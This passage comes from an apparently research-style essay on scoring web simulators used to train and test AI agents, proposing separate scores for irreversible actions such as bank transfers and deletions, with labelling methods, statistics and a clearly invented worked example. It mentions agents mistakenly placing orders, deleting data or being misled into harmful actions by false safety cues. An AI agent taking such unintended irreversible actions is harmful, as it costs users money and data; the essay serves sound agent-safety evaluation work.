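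Zheng and colleagues warn in Code2World's impact statement that a simulator could invent "incorrect safety cues" and so mislead an agent into a harmful action. Their results don't show how often this happens. They report scores for each of the two test datasets, but not for payments or deletions within them.

The wording of Code2World's input may also make it hard to test failed actions fairly. A program rewrites each recorded action as a description of its expected effect. A tap comes with an instruction to expect the button at that location to trigger, and typed text comes with a statement that the field must now contain it. Zheng and colleagues describe this as part of preparing the training data, but the test inputs presumably use the same format. If a bank refuses a transfer, the simulator would have to predict the refusal despite an instruction to expect the button to work.

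### Scores that come closer

A few published scores come closer to a breakdown by consequence. GlobeBench's irreversibility category comes closest, but none of its 18 items use web pages. EnvSimBench separates tool calls that change stored data from those that do not, but does not separate serious changes from trivial ones.

The error-handling tests in *Qwen-AgentWorld* group actions by outcome rather than by how serious their consequences could be, so a failed attempt to delete a customer's records could count the same as a failed attempt to open a missing file. StateAliasBench's file family includes real deletions but combines them with copies and moves.

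These findings apply only to the evaluations named here, and others may report consequential actions separately.

### Why builders leave these actions out

The bans on irreversible actions in Xiao and colleagues' prompts are sensible, even though they leave gaps in the test data. On a live website, an order costs money and creates work for the shop, and a post reaches other people. A crawler that placed even one unwanted order per thousand sessions would have placed nearly 300 during WebWorld's random crawl.

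Privacy is another reason, because the page after a purchase often shows a name, an address and part of a card number. Xiao and colleagues used publicly accessible pages but did not automatically remove personal information from them, and they advise against using WebWorld in privacy-critical applications. Collecting and publishing pages from people's bank accounts would be much riskier.

Irreversible actions are also hard to record more than once. After an agent deletes the loan agreement, the next recording needs another document, and perhaps another account. To record both an accepted and a refused transfer from the same page, an evaluator has to control the balance and the daily limit, which a visitor to a live bank site cannot do.

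An average dominated by navigation is the right measure for some purposes. An agent spends most of its steps finding pages, opening menus and filling in fields, so a simulator that gets these right can be useful for training even if it predicts payments poorly. Training on sessions simulated by WebWorld raised Qwen3-8B's overall success rate on WebArena from 9.8% to 20.7%. The average is a problem when someone uses it to decide whether an agent can safely rehearse a transfer in the simulator.

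Most of these reasons concern live sites and real accounts, so they do not explain why Chae and colleagues did not break down their scores by consequence. Their 100 test items come from a sandbox, where an order costs nothing and exposes nobody's card details. They could have labelled those items by consequence without placing any new orders, although 100 items may include too few orders and deletions for a reliable score.

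## How to build a separate score for consequential actions

When only 2% of the transitions in a test set are consequential, a simulator can get all of them wrong and lose just two points on its average. A gain of about two points on navigation would hide the loss completely. For any number of groups, the average is

$$A = \sum_k p_k A_k, \qquad \sum_k p_k = 1$$

where $p_k$ is a group's share of the transitions and $A_k$ is the accuracy on that group.

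Readers can't reliably work backwards from the average either. With two groups,

$$A_{\text{con}} = \frac{A - (1-p)\,A_{\text{nav}}}{p}$$

and dividing by $p = 0.02$ multiplies any error in $A$ by 50. An uncertainty of one point in the overall score becomes 50 points in the score for consequential actions.

A test with few consequential actions can also hide differences between models. Three quarters of the tool calls in EnvSimBench change stored data, and Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B predicted the data about 10 points more accurately overall than DeepSeek-V3.2. Both models made mistakes only on calls that changed data. If only 2% of the calls did so, Qwen would score 98.5% and DeepSeek 98.2%.

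### Labels from people and from models

A separate score needs a label for every transition. In WebGuard, by Zheng and colleagues, trained annotators labeled 4,939 actions on 193 websites in 22 domains. Each annotator spent up to an hour on a site looking for actions that change something, and filled in any form that an action required. Three reviewers then checked the labels and page snapshots. The final counts are 1,108 HIGH, 2,284 LOW and 1,564 SAFE, which add up to 17 more than the stated total of 4,939.

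HIGH actions make up 22% of the data because the annotators were looking for state-changing actions, so this figure does not measure how common they are in ordinary browsing. The annotators carried out an action only when they could not otherwise judge its risk. This avoided unwanted orders, but it probably left many HIGH actions without a real next page to compare with a prediction. WebGuard can therefore supply labelling rules and examples for a simulator test, but not most of the correct answers.

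Labelling actions with a language model would be cheaper, but the models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2025 often missed HIGH actions. The table shows the lowest and highest recall (the share of a tier's actions that a model identified) across four test sets. For the untrained models, the range covers both text and screenshot input.

| Model | Recall on HIGH actions | Recall on LOW actions |
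|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24–55% | 58–93% |
| o3 | 26–51% | 67–91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 30–51% | 60–80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56–80% | 7–75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on WebGuard | 67–90% | 87–92% |

GPT-4o-mini found more HIGH actions than the larger models, but it missed most LOW actions when given screenshots, presumably because it rated many of them HIGH. The trained model did best overall. Its lowest HIGH recall, 67%, was on social and entertainment sites, which were absent from its training data.

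Some later models had similar trouble. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark that sorts computer actions into allowed, unrelated and unsafe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 48% of the unsafe ones. OSGuard's categories differ from WebGuard's. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested and may do better.

Even a fairly accurate labelling model can produce a poor test set when consequential actions are rare. If 20 of 1,000 transitions are consequential, a model that finds half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 59 transitions, 49 of them harmless. The ten it misses are probably those with the least obvious button labels, which may also be the hardest for a simulator to predict. People would need to check every flagged transition and a sample of the others.

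### Labels from network traffic and databases

An evaluator can also label an action by its observed effect. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses network traffic for this. Its web agent explores different paths and must detect when it can no longer go back. Before acting, it flags most button clicks and Enter key presses, except on buttons with harmless labels such as "search". Afterwards, it checks the browser's requests. GET requests normally only fetch data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something. On WebArena's sites, this check confirmed only about 37% of the flagged actions as state-changing.

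Traffic is easy to record but identifies consequential actions only approximately. A site can use POST for a search, and some sites log a user out through an ordinary GET link. Labeling by traffic does have the advantage of giving refused and successful payments the same label, since both normally send the same kind of request.

A more direct method is to compare the site's database before and after the action. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, which agents operate through code instead of web pages. A program lists every row that was added, deleted or modified, ignoring changes to fields the evaluator has excluded, such as update times. On the bank's site, a £200 transfer would add a payment and change a balance, while opening "Statements" would change nothing of interest.

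This method would mislabel a refused transfer as navigation, because a refusal leaves the database unchanged. An evaluator could avoid this by first running each click in a situation where it succeeds, then applying the resulting label to every version of that click, including refusals.

A list of changed rows also doesn't show whether the user can undo the changes. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tests this by running a recovery drill with the database's own tools and counting data as permanently lost only if it is still missing afterwards. For a website, the evaluator could try the options a customer has, such as a recycle bin or a "Cancel order" button, and compare the database again.

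The database may still omit effects on other people. Agent-Diff's copies leave out notifications because the agent would not see them. A copy of the bank would need to record the email to R. Osei, since restoring the balance does not unsend it. A person could then assign the final tier using WebGuard's definitions and the recorded effects.

The comparison program itself needs testing. Before its main experiment, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* deliberately damaged data in every database system it used and required the program to detect the damage.

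### Real outcomes from resettable copies

With a resettable copy of a website, an evaluator can send money or delete a file, record the real next page, and restore the starting state. *WebHarbor* (2026) provides copies of 153 websites with 3,518 tasks. A language model classified 448 of the tasks as involving a transaction or booking and 1,253 as making a lasting change. The copies were built to train and test agents, but an evaluator could also use them to record transitions for a simulator test.

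*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) used a coding agent to make 149 copies of websites from screenshots. On average, each copy cost $3.60 and took 83.5 minutes to make. Programs can read each site's database directly. In a small human evaluation, the sites' functions worked 90% of the time, but the programs that check whether an agent completed its task were right only 76% of the time. The most common cause of their errors was a reset that filled the site with different random content.

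Copies mainly cover the functions their builders planned for. WebHarbor starts from a list of tasks and reproduces the pages and data those tasks need. Most tasks describe something a user wants to achieve, so the copies may have few realistic refusals, such as a declined card or a used-up daily limit. Adding tasks that should fail would help, but someone still has to know the real site's rules. If a coding agent invents a bank's limits from screenshots, the test compares the simulator with another model's guess. Pysklo and colleagues reduce this problem by testing their copies against the real services' responses.

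Faults in a copy can also make correct predictions look wrong. In a pilot study of 26 WebHarbor sites, 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. If the "Transfer" button on a copy of a bank's site did nothing, a simulator that correctly predicted the real bank's response would be marked down for a false success. WebHarbor's human reviewers now carry out every task and send faults back for repair, usually over two or three rounds.

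A simulator test should save the database immediately before and after each click, because scoring can overwrite the agent's result. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose scoring function reset the database, replayed the correct solution and never restored the agent's result. A separate program that scored the session afterwards then treated the correct solution's data as the agent's.

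Evaluators can use live websites instead of copies, but they cannot see the outcome of an action they block. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents work on 144 real platforms and blocks the one request that would place the order or submit the application. The blocked request contains the submitted details, which for a purchase could include the item and delivery address. Because the request never reaches the server, it does not reveal whether the site would have accepted it, and it produces no real confirmation page. These requests could still help an evaluator check that a copied site submits the same details as the original.

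### The same click with different outcomes

An evaluator can test for false success by clicking "Transfer" on a resettable copy of the bank's website, once with enough of the daily limit left and once with none. The simulator has to predict the confirmation in the first case and the refusal in the second.

This extends the strict pairs in StateAliasBench to website payments. The simulator's input must include some evidence of how the two cases in a pair differ, such as an earlier notice that the daily limit is used up.

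Cancellation needs a later page, because a customer who clicks "Cancel" has not made the same click as one who confirms. The evaluator can record three sessions in which a customer makes the payment, has it refused, or cancels it. All three then return to the start page and open "Statements", which should list the payment only in the first case. If a simulator guesses independently each time and lists the payment with probability $q$, it gets all three pages right with probability

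$$q(1-q)^2 \le \frac{4}{27} \approx 15\%$$

A simulator that always lists the payment, or never does, gets none of these sets right.

### Counting false successes and other errors

For each consequential action, the evaluator first compares the predicted outcome with the real one.

| Real outcome | Simulator predicts success | Simulator predicts failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Correct success ($a$) | False failure ($b$) |
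| Failure | False success ($c$) | Correct failure ($d$) |

Two rates follow from these counts:

$$\text{false-success rate} = \frac{c}{c+d}, \qquad \text{false-failure rate} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

The false-success rate needs a second measure alongside it, since a simulator that always predicts failure has a false-success rate of zero. An unreadable prediction should still count as an error. Liu and colleagues keep such predictions in the denominator in StateAliasBench, so a simulator can't improve its score by producing unusable output on the hard items.

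The false-success rate is the share of real failures that the simulator predicts as successes, so it doesn't fall just because failures are rare. A simulator that always predicts success has a false-success rate of 100%, even if the bank refuses very few transfers.

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes close to publishing this measure for simulated software tools. A language-model judge rated 86.2% of the simulator's responses to difficult test calls as correct. Of the mistakes, 10.0% were false successes, 58.3% were invented errors on valid calls, and 31.5% had the right status but the wrong content. False successes were therefore about 1.4% of all responses. The false-success rate would be the number of false successes divided by the number of calls that should have failed.

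The low share of false successes contrasts with the optimism that WebWorld (Xiao et al.) describes. The SynthTools simulator checks whether a call is valid before writing a response, which may make it more likely to refuse. It can also use the tool's documented rules, while a web simulator must often infer a site's rules from its pages.

When the outcome is right, the evaluator still has to check the details. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares an agent's final database with the correct one field by field, and rejects results such as a refund for the wrong order or a duplicate support ticket. A similar program could check a simulator's predicted page. It should require the recipient, amount and balance to match exactly, but ignore the payment reference and time.

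Agent-Diff checks for side effects by failing an agent if the database contains any change that the task does not explain. A similar test for simulators could count both real changes that the simulator leaves out and predicted changes that never happened. This is straightforward if the simulator outputs its stored data. If it outputs only pages, the evaluator can have it predict the "Statements" page next and look for the £3 fee.

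### Weighting errors by severity

Sending £2,000 to the wrong person is worse than missing a £3 fee, so an evaluator may want some errors to count for more. A weighted error score could be

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j w_j e_j$$

where $e_j$ is the number of errors of type $j$, $w_j$ is the weight for that type, and $n$ is the number of consequential items.

One objection to such a score is that its weights are arbitrary. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which tracks the risk of an agent's actions, uses 12 hand-written rules to combine three levels of reversibility with other factors into five risk levels. The rules refer to known kinds of failure, but according to the paper, its mathematical method would work with any consistent set of rules. Two careful teams could therefore choose different scales and rank the same simulators differently.

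Evaluators can limit this problem by publishing the unweighted counts and showing which weights would change the ranking. Suppose one simulator makes 2 HIGH errors and 10 LOW errors, while another makes 4 HIGH and 3 LOW. If a LOW error has a weight of 1, the first simulator is better when a HIGH error has a weight above 3.5. Readers can then decide whether a HIGH error should weigh more or less than that for their use. For payments, evaluators could also weight each error by the amount of money sent wrongly, although this ignores harms such as a breach of privacy.

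### How many items a score needs

Small groups give imprecise scores. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy $\hat p$ measured on $n$ independent items is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 50 items and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 11 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 246 items. Some groups in EnvSimBench contain only four to six items, and Liu and colleagues warn that a single item in these groups changes the score by 17 to 25 points.

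That formula breaks down when a simulator makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Instead, one can ask how high the true error rate $e$ could be if a perfect run still had a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero errors in 300 items puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, while zero errors in the 18 items of GlobeBench's irreversibility category would only put it below about 15%.

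Ordinary browsing would be a very inefficient way to collect enough items. If 2% of transitions are consequential, collecting 300 consequential items takes about 15,000 transitions. If 5% of those consequential actions fail, collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 transitions. With a resettable site, the evaluator can create the failures deliberately.

Repeated items from the same site add less information than items from different sites, since a simulator that misunderstands one bank's form may fail on every transfer there. With $m$ items per site and a correlation $\rho$ between their results, the effective number of items is

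$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If items from the same site have a correlation of 0.2, fifty items from five sites give about as much information as 18 independent items, and the margin of error grows from 11 points to about 19. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* handles a similar problem by treating its 30 tasks, not its 4,320 runs, as the independent units when it calculates margins of error.

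### A worked example with invented data

Published work already contains most of the necessary parts, including human risk labels, resettable sites, database comparisons, and pairs of cases with the same screen but different results. Apart from the pairs, these are mainly used to test agents or guard against their mistakes. Combining the parts into one score for web simulators is a proposal, as are the shared labels for successful and refused clicks and the three-session test for cancellation.

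The following test set is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. An evaluator records 400 transitions on a copy of the bank's site. To label them, the evaluator runs each click in a situation where it succeeds and compares the database before and after:

- 300 transitions come from clicks that change nothing lasting, so they are navigation.
- 40 come from clicks whose changes the customer can fully undo, such as renaming an account.
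- 60 come from clicks that the customer cannot undo. They form 30 pairs, 20 for transfers and 10 for deletions, and in each pair the bank accepts the action once and refuses it once.

Two simulators, X and Y, predict all 400 results. On the 60 irreversible items, their outcomes are as follows.

| Result | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success predicted correctly, all details right | 20 | 22 |
| Success predicted correctly, wrong amount or object | 4 | 1 |
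| Success predicted correctly, side effect missed | 5 | 3 |
| False failure | 1 | 4 |
| Refusal predicted correctly | 12 | 27 |
| False success | 18 | 3 |

The breakdown by consequence then looks like this.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 300 items | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| Reversible changes, 40 items | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Irreversible actions fully correct, 60 items | 53.3% | 81.7% |
| False-success rate, 30 refusals | 60.0% | 10.0% |
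| False-failure rate, 30 accepted actions | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Both halves of the pair fully correct, 30 pairs | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| Average, weighted to ordinary use | 92.0% | 89.8% |

The last row assumes that ordinary use is 95% navigation, 3% reversible changes and 2% irreversible actions. X has the higher average because it is 3 points better at navigation, but it shows a refused action as successful six times as often as Y. A simple average over the 400 test items would put Y ahead, by 88.5% to 86.3%, because the test set contains a far larger share of irreversible actions than ordinary use does.

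X's 53.3% on irreversible actions is also only 3.3 points above what a simulator would score if it always predicted success and got every detail right. Such a simulator would score 50% but get no pairs right.

Thirty refusals are enough to separate these two simulators. Using Wilson's method for small samples, the 95% intervals for their false-success rates are about 42% to 75% for X and 3% to 26% for Y. The 2.5-point difference on reversible changes comes from a single item and could easily be chance.

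The choice of weights matters little in this case. Y makes fewer errors of every type except false failures, where it makes three more than X. If all other errors have a weight of 1, X scores better only when false failures have a weight above about 6.7. A weight that high might suit someone whose main worry is an agent that learns to pay twice. For an agent that rehearses each transfer before sending it, Y would be the better choice.
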